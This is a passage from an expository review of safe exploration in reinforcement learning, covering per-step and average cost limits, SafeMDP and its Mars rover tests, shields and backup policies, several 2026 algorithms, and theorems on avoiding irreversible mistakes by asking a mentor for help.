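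*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction for humanoid and flying robots, and points out that such a cap on the expected number of unsafe steps is sufficient but not necessary for keeping the chance of entering a danger zone acceptable. A policy that enters the zone in only 0.5 per cent of runs, but spends ten steps there each time, has an expected 0.05 unsafe steps per run. It would break a cap of 0.01 even though its chance of entering the zone is acceptable.

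### A limit at every step

For a Mars rover, where a single failure can end the mission, safety on average is not much use. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put the limit on each action. At every step h, the cost g(s_h, a_h) must satisfy

Pr[ g(s_h, a_h) ≤ b_h ] = 1.

The limit b_h can change from one step to the next, so the formula can also express a total limit for the whole episode. If the robot may do at most 1 unit of damage in a shift and has already done 0.3, the limit for its next action is 0.7.

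Three hypothetical policies show how the limits differ. The first crashes in 1 per cent of episodes, doing 10 units of damage each time. The second does 0.1 units of damage in a single action in every episode. The third does 0.05 units at each of 100 steps.

| Limit | Rare crash | One small scratch | Slow wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode at most 0.1 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
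| Chance of a crash per episode at most 1% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Total cost of every episode at most 0.1 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Cost of every action at most 0.1 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The shrinking budget is therefore useful because it accounts for slow wear, which a fixed limit on each action misses. The 2023 paper also includes a cap on *expected* visits to unsafe states among the problems its formula covers. The 2024 survey, by the same lead author, groups that cap with limits on averages instead. The survey's grouping seems right, because a system with a small chance of crashing can stay within a limit on the average even though it can't guarantee safety.

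Safety is hard to guarantee with certainty because an agent may reach a state where every action exceeds the safety limit. Wachi and Hashimoto's group therefore assume an emergency stop that can return the agent to its starting state from anywhere. That may be reasonable for a robot in a laboratory, but the Cruise car had no such stop. The group accepts that these stops can be expensive when people have to intervene. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) does not assume an emergency stop. Its agent cannot break off once it has started, so every action must leave it a way to stay safe indefinitely.

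The agent also does not know the costs before it acts. The 2023 paper assumes that it has an estimate μ(s, a) and a margin Γ(s, a) for each cost, and that all the true costs lie within these margins of their estimates with probability at least 1 − α. The agent may then take an action only if μ + Γ ≤ b. Suppose the limit b is 0.1 and the robot meets a new floor. It estimates the damage from water at 0.02 with a margin of 0.03, and from solvent at 0.05 with a margin of 0.2. It may use water but not solvent, although both estimates are below the limit.

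In practice, "with certainty" has come to mean "with high probability, if the margins are right". The definition therefore depends on calibrated uncertainty where calibration is weakest. If the margin for solvent on carpet were 0.04, the robot would apply the solvent and ruin the carpet.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

All these limits can apply only to the policy an agent ends up with or to every policy it uses during training. Yang and colleagues distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by its requirement that the intermediate policies be safe too. Wachi, Shen and Sui sorted the published algorithms by whether they have proofs of safety during training and for the final policy. Many of the best-known algorithms cap expected cost and have neither proof. Algorithms that limit every step usually have both, though under strong assumptions.

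Ray and colleagues measured both stages on 18 simulated tasks in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. By the end of training, two algorithms that adjusted the fine as they learned exceeded the cap by only 2 to 3 per cent as much as an algorithm that ignored safety. Over the whole of training, they still touched hazards about a quarter as often as that algorithm, although the cap allowed some of this contact. They were also much less useful, earning 24 and 33 per cent of its reward.

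The average cost over training, which Ray and colleagues call the cost rate, is a better measure than the final policy's cost alone, but it can hide an early disaster. In a run of 100,000 episodes, a robot could crash in each of the first 1,000, endangering anyone nearby, and then never crash again. At a cost of 10 per crash, its average is 0.1 per episode, which meets the same cap as before. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can average away a bad start.

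Developers can avoid unsafe exploration by training an agent in a simulator or on recorded data, where mistakes harm nobody. This pretraining also leaves the agent less to learn on site. However, Yang and colleagues argue that good enough simulators are rarely available for robots and driving. An agent that keeps learning after it moves to a new building will also continue to explore there.

### The definitions on an island

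The island test from Leike and colleagues is small enough to use for comparing the definitions. The robot can read its distance from the water. They required it to reach the goal without entering the water "even during learning", but both algorithms they tested went in more than 100 times.

A cap on average cost could permit nearly all of that. Training lasted a million steps, with at most 100 steps per episode, so it contained at least 10,000 episodes. An agent that entered the water 100 times would average at most 0.01 entries per episode and would meet a cap of 0.01.

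δ-safety forbids the water, because a broken robot cannot go home. Unfortunately it also forbids the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the robot cannot return from there either, and the designers would have to add an exception.

Hans and colleagues would call a cell next to the water critical if the reward for falling in is below τ. A safe policy never moves from a safe state to a critical one, so the robot would have to stay off the cells next to the water. On an island two cells wide, every cell is next to the water, so the robot has nowhere safe to start.

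The limit at every step fits the island best, and the robot can meet it by using the distance reading. Each move changes the distance to water by at most one, so any move is safe at a reading of 2 or more, and at a reading of 1 the robot can go back the way it came. A robot that starts inland and follows this rule stays out of the water from its first episode, though it may miss a goal that it can reach only along the shore. Algorithms that gradually enlarge a known safe region use the same kind of reasoning. The rule requires the robot to know beforehand that the reading changes gradually and that zero means water.

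### Who supplies the safety signal

In the island environment, the designers both identified water as the danger and built a sensor for it. The other approaches also need human input. Hans and colleagues' method relies on a reward that drops when the plant suffers damage. Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs no list of dangers, but their rover started with a height map from orbit and engineers' figures for the slopes it could climb. Safety Gym supplies the cost functions, but the designer must set the threshold.

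Critics say that constraints therefore only move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing a good cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that developers can learn cost functions from human feedback, just as they learn rewards. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards, since a rule against hitting people is relevant whatever the robot is building. This is a good answer for familiar dangers, but it would not have helped the cleaning robot. Its reward already included a penalty for damaging floors, and turning that penalty into a cost would not have provided the missing information that solvent damages carpet.

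The timing of the signal also matters. Safety Gym's default cost is 1 when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the cost alone gives no warning before the first collision, whereas the distance reading on the island does. Yang and colleagues conclude that safe exploration is almost impossible for an agent that knows nothing about its environment, because it can discover a danger only by running into it. If the danger is a trap, a state with lasting bad consequences from which the agent cannot return, the agent has no chance to use what it learned.

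## Methods that explore outward from known safe behaviour

An agent can discover a danger without running into it if it can learn about nearby states or actions from measurements of safe ones. Most safe exploration methods rely on this. They start from a few states or actions that the designers know to be safe, infer which neighbouring ones must also be safe, try those, and use the new measurements to extend the safe area again.

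Suppose a rover tips over on slopes steeper than 20 degrees, and its designers know that the slope of the ground changes by at most 3 degrees per metre. The rover measures a slope of 5 degrees where it stands. Even if the ground steepens at the maximum rate, the slope won't reach 20 degrees for (20 − 5)/3 = 5 metres, so everything within 5 metres is safe. If the reading may be 2 degrees too low, the true slope could be 7 degrees, and the safe distance shrinks to (20 − 7)/3, or about 4.3 metres.

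The rover can then drive 4 metres and measure again. If it reads 8 degrees, the slope is at most 10, and the rover can go another 3.3 metres. If it reads 17, the slope may be as much as 19 degrees, and the rover can go only another third of a metre, which clears no new ground. The safe area grows only because real terrain is usually gentler than the worst case.

### SafeMDP, step by step

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state s has a safety value r(s), which the agent can measure with some noise. A state is safe if r(s) is at least a threshold h. In the slope example, r is the slope with a minus sign and h is −20.

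The agent first estimates r at every state with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of r at two states are correlated. Given the measurements so far, the process assigns each state a mean μ(s), which is the best guess of r(s), and a standard deviation σ(s). The standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty, so it is small near measured states and large far from them.

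Next, the agent turns these estimates into confidence intervals. At round t the interval for a state is

μ_{t−1}(s) ± √β_t · σ_{t−1}(s),

where β_t sets how cautious the agent is. The agent keeps only the values that lie in every interval so far. Call the lower end of what remains l_t(s) and the upper end u_t(s).

Let Ŝ_{t−1} be the set of states that the agent could visit after the previous round, and L the most that r can change per unit of distance d. The states that now count as safe are

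S_t = { s : l_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝ_{t−1} }.

With l = −7, L = 3 and h = −20, this is the rover's 4.3 metres.

The agent is not yet allowed to visit every state in S_t. It can enter a new state only if it can reach that state in one step from Ŝ_{t−1} and get back to Ŝ_{t−1} without leaving S_t. The flat floor of a crater is safe to stand on, but SafeMDP keeps the rover off it if every way out is too steep to climb. Moldovan and Abbeel's method also required the agent to be able to return, but it had to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. SafeMDP avoids this by handling safety and reachability separately.

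To choose where to measure, the agent considers as candidates only the states where a reading as good as u_t would add at least one new state to S_t, and picks the one with the widest interval. Measuring a very uncertain state in the middle of the safe area is pointless if all its neighbours are already in the set. The agent takes the shortest safe path to its chosen state, measures, and starts the next round. It stops when the intervals at all candidate states are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

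Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. With the same probability, it finds, within a finite number of measurements, every state that any algorithm could reach and certify as safe with knowledge accurate to ε.

The proof requires a very cautious β:

β_t = 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ).

B limits how rough the function r can be, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements could give about r. If δ is 0.05 and γ_t is only 1, the second term is already about 44,600 at the tenth measurement. The intervals would then extend more than 200 standard deviations each way, and the rover would rarely find a new state to visit.

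In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues therefore fixed β at 2, which makes each interval extend about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the mean. Even if the Gaussian process describes the terrain correctly, the true value then falls below a given interval about 8 per cent of the time. The theorem does not cover this version, which also takes the safe set directly from the intervals and uses L only to decide which measurements would be useful.

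It still worked well on elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars. The simulated rover explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe move. When the rover wasn't required to have a way back, it soon got stuck. It crossed the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe move when the safety threshold was removed. When it simply measured the most uncertain safe place, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

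SafeMDP assumes that every move ends where the agent intended, but a rover on sand may skid. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to random movement by requiring a way back that stays safe even if the agent skids. The agent must know the probabilities of each move's possible outcomes beforehand. They tested the method in simulation and demonstrated it on a real robot arm handling unfamiliar objects.

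### Models, shields and backups

SafeMDP keeps a list of states, which is impractical for a robot with many joints and continuous movements. An agent can instead learn a model that predicts what each action will do. The agent keeps track of all the models that fit its data, and accepts a policy only if the policy would meet the safety limit in the worst of them.

A shield, also called a safety filter, checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces it if it is unsafe. Suppose a cleaning robot is 1 metre from a stairwell and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. It can stop in time from any speed up to √(2 × 0.5 × 1) = 1 metre per second. If its policy proposes a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the shield reduces it to 1. The robot can then explore freely below that speed. But if a wet floor halves its braking, the robot needs 2 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, so it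 goes over the edge even though the shield worked as designed.

Designers can allow for wet floors by assuming the robot's brakes are weak, but then it moves slowly even on dry floors. According to Yang and colleagues, hand-designed shields are usually too cautious in this way and leave the agent too little room to learn. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such systems often need special hardware and several coordinated robots.

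A third approach keeps a conservative policy as a backup and gives it control before the agent's own policy reaches an unsafe state. The backup has to be good at recovering. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested recovery controllers of different quality on simulated robots. With a controller that was too weak, the robot earned almost no reward and fell about three times as often as under PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no safety mechanism.

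### Three algorithms from 2026

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combined a backup policy with a learned model in an algorithm called SOOPER. Let d be the cost allowed per episode, c the cost so far, and Q a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the backup. Leaving aside the discounting of later costs, the agent may take its own action only if

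c + Q < d.

The backup takes over if the cost so far plus Q would exceed the budget. Q is the further cost that the model predicts plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 6. On familiar ground, the model predicts a further cost of 2 with a penalty of 1, so the total is 9 and the robot goes ahead. On unfamiliar ground, the predicted cost is the same but the penalty is 3, so the total is 11 and the backup takes over.

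The agent practises inside its learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A practice episode ends whenever the backup would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the backup would have earned. It therefore looks for ways to earn more reward than the backup without triggering it. It also earns a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. The data from those places shrink the penalty, so the backup takes over less often.

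Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also proved that the agent's average shortfall in reward, compared with the best safe policy, tends to zero. The proofs assume that, from every state, the backup's expected further cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. This is a strong assumption, because the backup may take over in states it would never have reached by itself.

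*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that draws several plausible models at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened limit in every one, instead of using an uncertainty penalty. Suppose the limit is 5 and a policy would reach 1, 2 and 9 in three sampled models. SBSRL rejects the policy because of the third model, even though the average of 4 would pass.

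If there are enough samples, at least one is probably close to the real environment, so a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in reality. The number M that the proof requires is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−D · (B²/2 + φ))),

where D is the number of quantities that describe the state, B bounds the error of the initial model, and φ grows as the designer demands a closer match. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, one quantity requires about 440 samples, two require 66,000 and four require 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large, and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

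SBSRL also requires each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertain territory. When no safe policy can do so, exploration ends.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, returned to a finite list of states like SafeMDP's. The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, instead averages the measurements within a fixed distance λ. A new measurement changes only the averages nearby, so each update takes the same time however much data the agent has. However, the average may be wrong by up to L · λ, and more data does not remove this error. The algorithm also needs more measurements to enlarge the safe set, which matters if a rover has to drive to each one.

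| | SOOPER | SBSRL | CoLSafe-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Expected cost per episode | Expected cost per episode | Every state visited |
| Main simulated tests | Five control and driving tasks with altered physics | Swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart | A random grid and Mars terrain |
| Violations in those tests | None | None | None |
| Final reward | Matched or beat the other methods that kept to the limit | Near the optimum | Similar to an older method on the grid, higher on Mars |
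| Real hardware | Race car, five runs | Race car, three runs | None |

The hardware tests of SOOPER and SBSRL both used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER began with a backup policy from a simulator, stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and by the end earned roughly twice the backup's reward. SBSRL began with recordings of real driving and also improved on its starting policy while staying within its limit. A version of SBSRL that checked only the average across its models incurred higher costs.

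These results are encouraging because the cars learned in the real world, not just in a simulator. But the safety limit was a cap on average cost. In the SBSRL test, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car could brush a tyre and still count as safe. Both algorithms also rely on somebody returning the car to a starting position after each episode. For the car, both used ensembles of neural networks instead of the Gaussian processes in their theory, so the tests give little evidence about whether the proofs' assumptions hold.

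On the Mars terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for an older algorithm based on Gaussian processes. The older algorithm entered an unsafe state once. Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as the older one. That cannot be the number of distinct places, because the map had only 1,600 cells (40 × 40) and a sixth of them were unsafe, but this does not affect the comparison of computing times.

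### When the assumptions are wrong

All these methods need a correct starting set of safe states. If the designers include a dangerous state, the agent may go there before it has measured anything. If the set is correct but too small, the agent may never get beyond it.

Yang and colleagues showed why in a simulation where an agent controls the acceleration of an object moving along a line and has to keep its position and speed within bounds. The true safe zone is the set of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe forever, and they measured how much of it their algorithm eventually found. When the agent started with exact knowledge only at the central state with zero acceleration, it found 0.04 per cent of the zone. With exact knowledge within a radius of 1, it found 0.44 per cent. When the radius was 2 for the state and still 1 for the acceleration, it found the whole zone.

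The jump occurs because the safe zone and the model limit each other. The agent can collect data only inside the zone, so a small zone gives it a poor model. A poor model leaves many possible outcomes for each untried action, and the agent must reject an action if any of them is unsafe. Exploration stops at what Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, when data from the zone would no longer improve the model and the agent cannot use the model to confirm that any new action is safe. By then the agent may have found much less than the full safe zone. On a simulated pendulum, their algorithm found only 52 per cent of it with its standard settings.

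The assumed smoothness bound L matters just as much. The true value for the moving object was 1.73.

| Assumed L | Share of the safe zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 16 per cent was therefore enough to stop exploration almost completely. An underestimate is worse, because it makes the agent unsafe. If the slope in the rover example can change by 6 degrees per metre rather than 3, a point 4.3 metres away could have a slope of 33 degrees. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value of L and lowering it until exploration begins, but never below the true value. However, an agent that doesn't know the true value cannot tell when to stop.

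Some dangers have no useful smoothness bound. The floor beside a stairwell is level right up to the edge, so measuring its slope gives no warning. Solvent that is harmless on one cell of concrete can ruin the carpet in the next cell. In such cases, designers need a measurement that changes gradually, like the distance reading on the island, and they have to know about the danger to choose one.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how often the shortcuts in working versions of these algorithms cause harm. They studied SafeOpt, the method that SafeMDP extends, which tunes a machine's settings and, unlike SafeMDP, can jump to any setting it classifies as safe. To their knowledge, every implementation had replaced the cautious intervals in the proofs with narrower ones, and they list SafeMDP among the examples.

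Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one randomly generated function, with intervals of two standard deviations. It tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs, or 29 per cent. In a separate test on 100 functions, the true function fell outside the intervals at some point in about 27 per cent of cases on average, but the rate varied greatly between functions. The 29 per cent is therefore not a typical failure rate, though it shows that using two standard deviations, a reasonable-looking shortcut, can fail often.

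Newer formulas give intervals that are proven and narrow enough to use, but they require a bound on the function's norm, a measure of its roughness. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound makes the algorithm too cautious, while too low a bound may make it unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues consider this norm very hard to know in practice, so they built a version whose safety depends instead on L and a limit on the measurement noise.

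*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and gives a method for overestimating the norm from data, with a proof of safety. However, L has a physical meaning, so an engineer may know it from experience. Fiedler and colleagues point out that an agent cannot safely estimate L by trial, because each trial must already be safe.

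A Gaussian process with the wrong kernel can also make wrong predictions with high confidence far from its data. SOOPER and SBSRL respond only to their models' estimated uncertainty, so neither would stop the robot with the solvent if every model predicted that carpet behaves like concrete.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can supply the starting policy, as it did for SOOPER's race car. The designers then need a limit on how far the simulator may differ from reality. One way to allow for the difference is to vary mass, friction and other parameters in the simulator over wide ranges, and accept only behaviour that is safe across all of them. This protects against wrong values for effects that the simulator includes, but not against effects that it omits. A robot trained on floors with every possible level of friction may still not have learned how solvent affects carpet.

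An agent can also learn from a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of its actions. *SafeDojo* (2026) used one to teach robots both how to make progress on a task and what to avoid, without hand-written safety rules or risky trials. The method also did well on physical robots. However, the world model is learned from data, so its simulated accidents can only be as realistic as that data allows.

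The main advantage of simulation is that it allows many more runs than hardware does. An algorithm that fails in 29 per cent of runs has nearly a one-in-five chance of getting through five runs without a failure, so a small hardware test could easily miss the problem that Fiedler and colleagues found.

But a simulation also gives researchers information and repeated attempts that they would not have with a real robot. Yang and colleagues could calculate the true L for their moving object. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration on the Mars terrain. A rover that has just landed cannot safely try out different settings, because a bad one could send it into a crater.

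## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and learning by asking for help

A rover stuck at the bottom of a crater has learned about the danger too late to avoid it. Exploring outward from safe ground prevents such mistakes only if the agent can detect the danger from measurements of safe places. Otherwise, it needs another source of information, such as a mentor, a trusted person or system it can ask what to do.

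### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the Heaven or Hell problem, in which an agent has two actions it has never tried and no way to tell them apart beforehand. One leads to Heaven, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, which gives 0 at every step. The agent can never leave either state.

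An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, which here is the policy that goes to Heaven. Suppose the agent picks the left-hand action with probability p. Its expected regret over the next T steps is pT if left leads to Hell and (1 − p)T if left leads to Heaven. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, whatever p is. In the worst case, then, the agent can do no better than toss a coin. Staying at the start out of caution doesn't help, because the agent gets no reward there and its regret is T in both cases.

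Learning theorists usually require only that regret grow more slowly than time, so that the average regret per step tends to zero. In Heaven or Hell, this average stays at 0.5 however long the agent runs, because only one choice matters and the agent can make it only once.

### Theorems that limit the cost of one mistake

Most theorems about trial and error avoid the problem by assuming that no single mistake does too much damage. Many assume that someone resets the agent after every episode. If an episode lasts 100 steps, an agent that chooses Hell loses 100 points once and chooses Heaven from then on. Over a million steps, the loss averages 0.0001 points per step. Other theorems assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can leave Hell. According to Baumann and colleagues, a weaker condition can be enough, namely that every state is escapable. From an escapable state,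 the agent can reach the states among which the best policy moves.

Some theorems instead redefine regret to compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. Every action in Hell is equally good, so an agent there has no further regret and counts as a success by this measure.

Theorems about safety constraints often have a similar gap. Liaw and Plaut (2025) explain in *Learning When Not to Learn* that these theorems generally assume that the agent knows a policy that meets the constraint with room to spare, and that a single step can break the constraint only by a limited amount. Suppose the cap on average cost is 1, the known policy has an average cost of 0.5 and no action has a cost above 10.5. The agent can then take an unknown action 5 per cent of the time and stay within the cap, since 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 1. If an action's cost has no upper limit, no percentage above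 zero guarantees that the average stays within the cap.

These assumptions suit a simulator, and people can undo many real mistakes too. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and needs a person to put it back. Their algorithm learned to detect and avoid such states, and to ask for help if it entered one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less human intervention than existing methods. But this help comes after the mistake, so it doesn't work for mistakes that people can't undo, such as killing someone.

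### A mentor alone is not enough

If a mentor knows the way to Heaven, an agent can make the right choice after asking once. Managing with few answers is much harder in a world full of such choices, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that it is impossible in general. For any agent whose number of requests grows more slowly than time, there is an environment where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

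Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk of catastrophe, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent makes 1,000 requests for help in a million steps. It learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 450,000 wrong guesses is about 1 in 77,000.

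The agent therefore needs some reason to expect that a few answers will settle many cases.

### What the agent has to know

Plaut and colleagues call their main assumption local generalization. Let πᵐ(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) the chance of avoiding a catastrophe after taking action a in s. Then, for all states s and s′,

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. The left-hand side is the change in safety when the agent follows, in s, the mentor's advice for s′. Suppose L is 0.2 and the mentor has told the cleaning robot to use water on a wool carpet. On another carpet at distance 0.1, the same advice adds at most 0.02 to the risk. At distance 5 the limit is 1, so the old advice guarantees nothing.

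Local generalization is not enough on its own, because the environment in the impossibility proof satisfies it. The new assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, which measures how many patterns a class of rules can fit. In the proof, the VC dimension was the number of sections, which grew with the length of the run.

The environment must also not concentrate too heavily on particular states. For some fixed σ, any set of states with probability q under a baseline distribution may come up next with probability at most q/σ. If q is 1 per cent and σ is 0.2, the limit is 5 per cent. An attacker who picks exact states breaks this condition, and the theorem then requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is stricter than a finite VC dimension. Suppose the mentor uses water whenever a carpet's pile is longer than some cut-off. The class of all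 such rules has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep choosing lengths from the range that is still undecided.

The agent must see its whole state, measure distances exactly and receive each answer before it acts. It does not need to know L or observe rewards. The mentor can be imperfect, but the agent's regret is then measured against that imperfect mentor.

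### The algorithm and its proof

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. A default learner proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks an action with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks the mentor, does as the mentor would, and stores the state with the answer.
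4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

To train the default learner, the agent also asks the mentor for help at random moments, about k times in T steps. Each time, it divides the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by about 2.7 and rescales the weights.

In the second step, the agent looks for a match in the action as well as the state. Suppose the robot is on a carpet very similar to one where the mentor used water, but the default learner proposes solvent. The mentor has used solvent only on concrete, which is very different from carpet, so the robot asks for help even though the carpet is familiar.

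The proof bounds the total added risk by multiplying the number of mistakes by the most risk each can add. The default learner disagrees with the mentor only a limited number of times, R, because the mentor's policy is among the candidates and the random checks reduce the weight of the others. If the agent acts on a wrong proposal, the mentor took the same action in a state at most ε away, so the mistake adds at most L · ε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most L · ε · R.

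A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but makes the agent ask for help more often, since filling an n-dimensional space with points ε apart takes roughly 1/εⁿ of them. Plaut and colleagues balance the two by setting ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one dimension and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is 0.001 and the agent makes about 32 mistakes, which together add about 0.03 to the risk over the whole run. The agent makes about 32,000 requests, nearly all of them random checks.

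An agent can avoid catastrophe without earning much reward. To cover reward as well, Plaut and colleagues assume that local generalization also holds for the probabilities of reaching each next state. They then split regret into what the agent loses by reaching worse states than the mentor would, and what it loses by acting worse than the mentor would in the states it does reach. A mistake can leave the agent in a worse state for all the remaining steps, so regret is at most T + 1 times the total added risk. In the example, this bound is about 30,000 points out of a possible million.

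Regret and requests both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the mentor's, while its requests become rarer. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can do both in an unknown, unbounded environment with traps and no resets. But the bound gets much weaker as the number of dimensions increases:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Bound as a share of a million steps | Bound as a share of a trillion steps |
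|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | 87% |

With 100 dimensions, the bound would allow the agent to ask for help at nearly every step. The algorithm is also too slow to run on realistic problems, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle but doesn't provide a usable method. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded data, so that the mentor's answers don't have to cover the whole space.

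### Earlier agents that ask

Li, Littman and Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning in 2008. Their learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. If one of eight candidate rules is correct, the learner can ask for the answer whenever the remaining rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so it asks at most seven times. With infinitely many candidates, it may have to keep asking forever. Plaut's agent avoids this by tolerating mistakes that do little harm.

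The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020 assigns a probability to each of its models of the world and plans for the worst case among the more probable ones. It can defer to a mentor when its own prospects look poor. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an unprecedented kind of event, and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues class the second guarantee with those that measure an agent's performance from its current state, so an irreversible mistake it had already made would not count against it.

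Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) does count losses from traps. Its mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible reward even if the mentor doesn't, which Plaut's theorem does not guarantee. However, Kosoy assumes finite numbers of states and hypotheses, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. An agent with a finite list of states can eventually ask about every one, but a robot will hardly ever see exactly the same scene twice, because details such as the light and the dirt on the floor change.

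Cohen and Hutter's agent and Kosoy's agent both have to update the probabilities of whole models of the world, which is rarely practical in a complex environment. Plaut's agent needs only distances, but these must be exact.

### Learning without a mentor

People also learn caution from accidents they survive, such as a bad case of food poisoning. Plaut's agent cannot learn this way because it learns only from the mentor's answers, but the agent that Liaw and Plaut describe learns from its own losses.

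In each round of the model, the agent receives an input x and can either follow a policy it learned earlier or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. An input's distance from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar it is. The agent starts with the information that its policy's reward is positive at the origin and that rewards change by at most L per unit of distance.

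Even with this knowledge, an agent cannot guard against large losses in some cases. Suppose L is 1 and all 1,000 inputs in a run are at distance 1,000. Following the policy might earn 1 point every time, so an agent that never tries it forgoes 1,000 points. But following the policy might instead earn −999, so a single try would lose 999 points. The agent faces the same dilemma as in Heaven or Hell. Liaw and Plaut also proved that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

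Their algorithm therefore abstains whenever an input is further from the origin than ln T. It divides the region inside that radius into small cells and follows its policy in each until the evidence shows that it does harm there. With k attempts in a cell, it stops for good once

average reward + margin(k) + allowance < 0.

The margin shrinks as 1/√k, and the allowance covers variation within the cell. Suppose the average stays at −2 and the allowance is 0.1. After 5 attempts, with a margin of 2.5, the average, margin and allowance add up to 0.6, so the agent tries again. After 9 attempts, the margin is about 1.86 and the total is −0.04, so the agent stops. A cleaning robot that followed this rule might damage nine floors before it stopped.

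If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, regret grows no faster than

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

up to a constant factor. The first term covers learning inside the region and the second covers the opportunities the agent misses outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, but the bound becomes useful only in very long runs. With one dimension and the constant set to 1, the first term alone is larger than T at a million rounds, and falls to 43 per cent of T at a billion.

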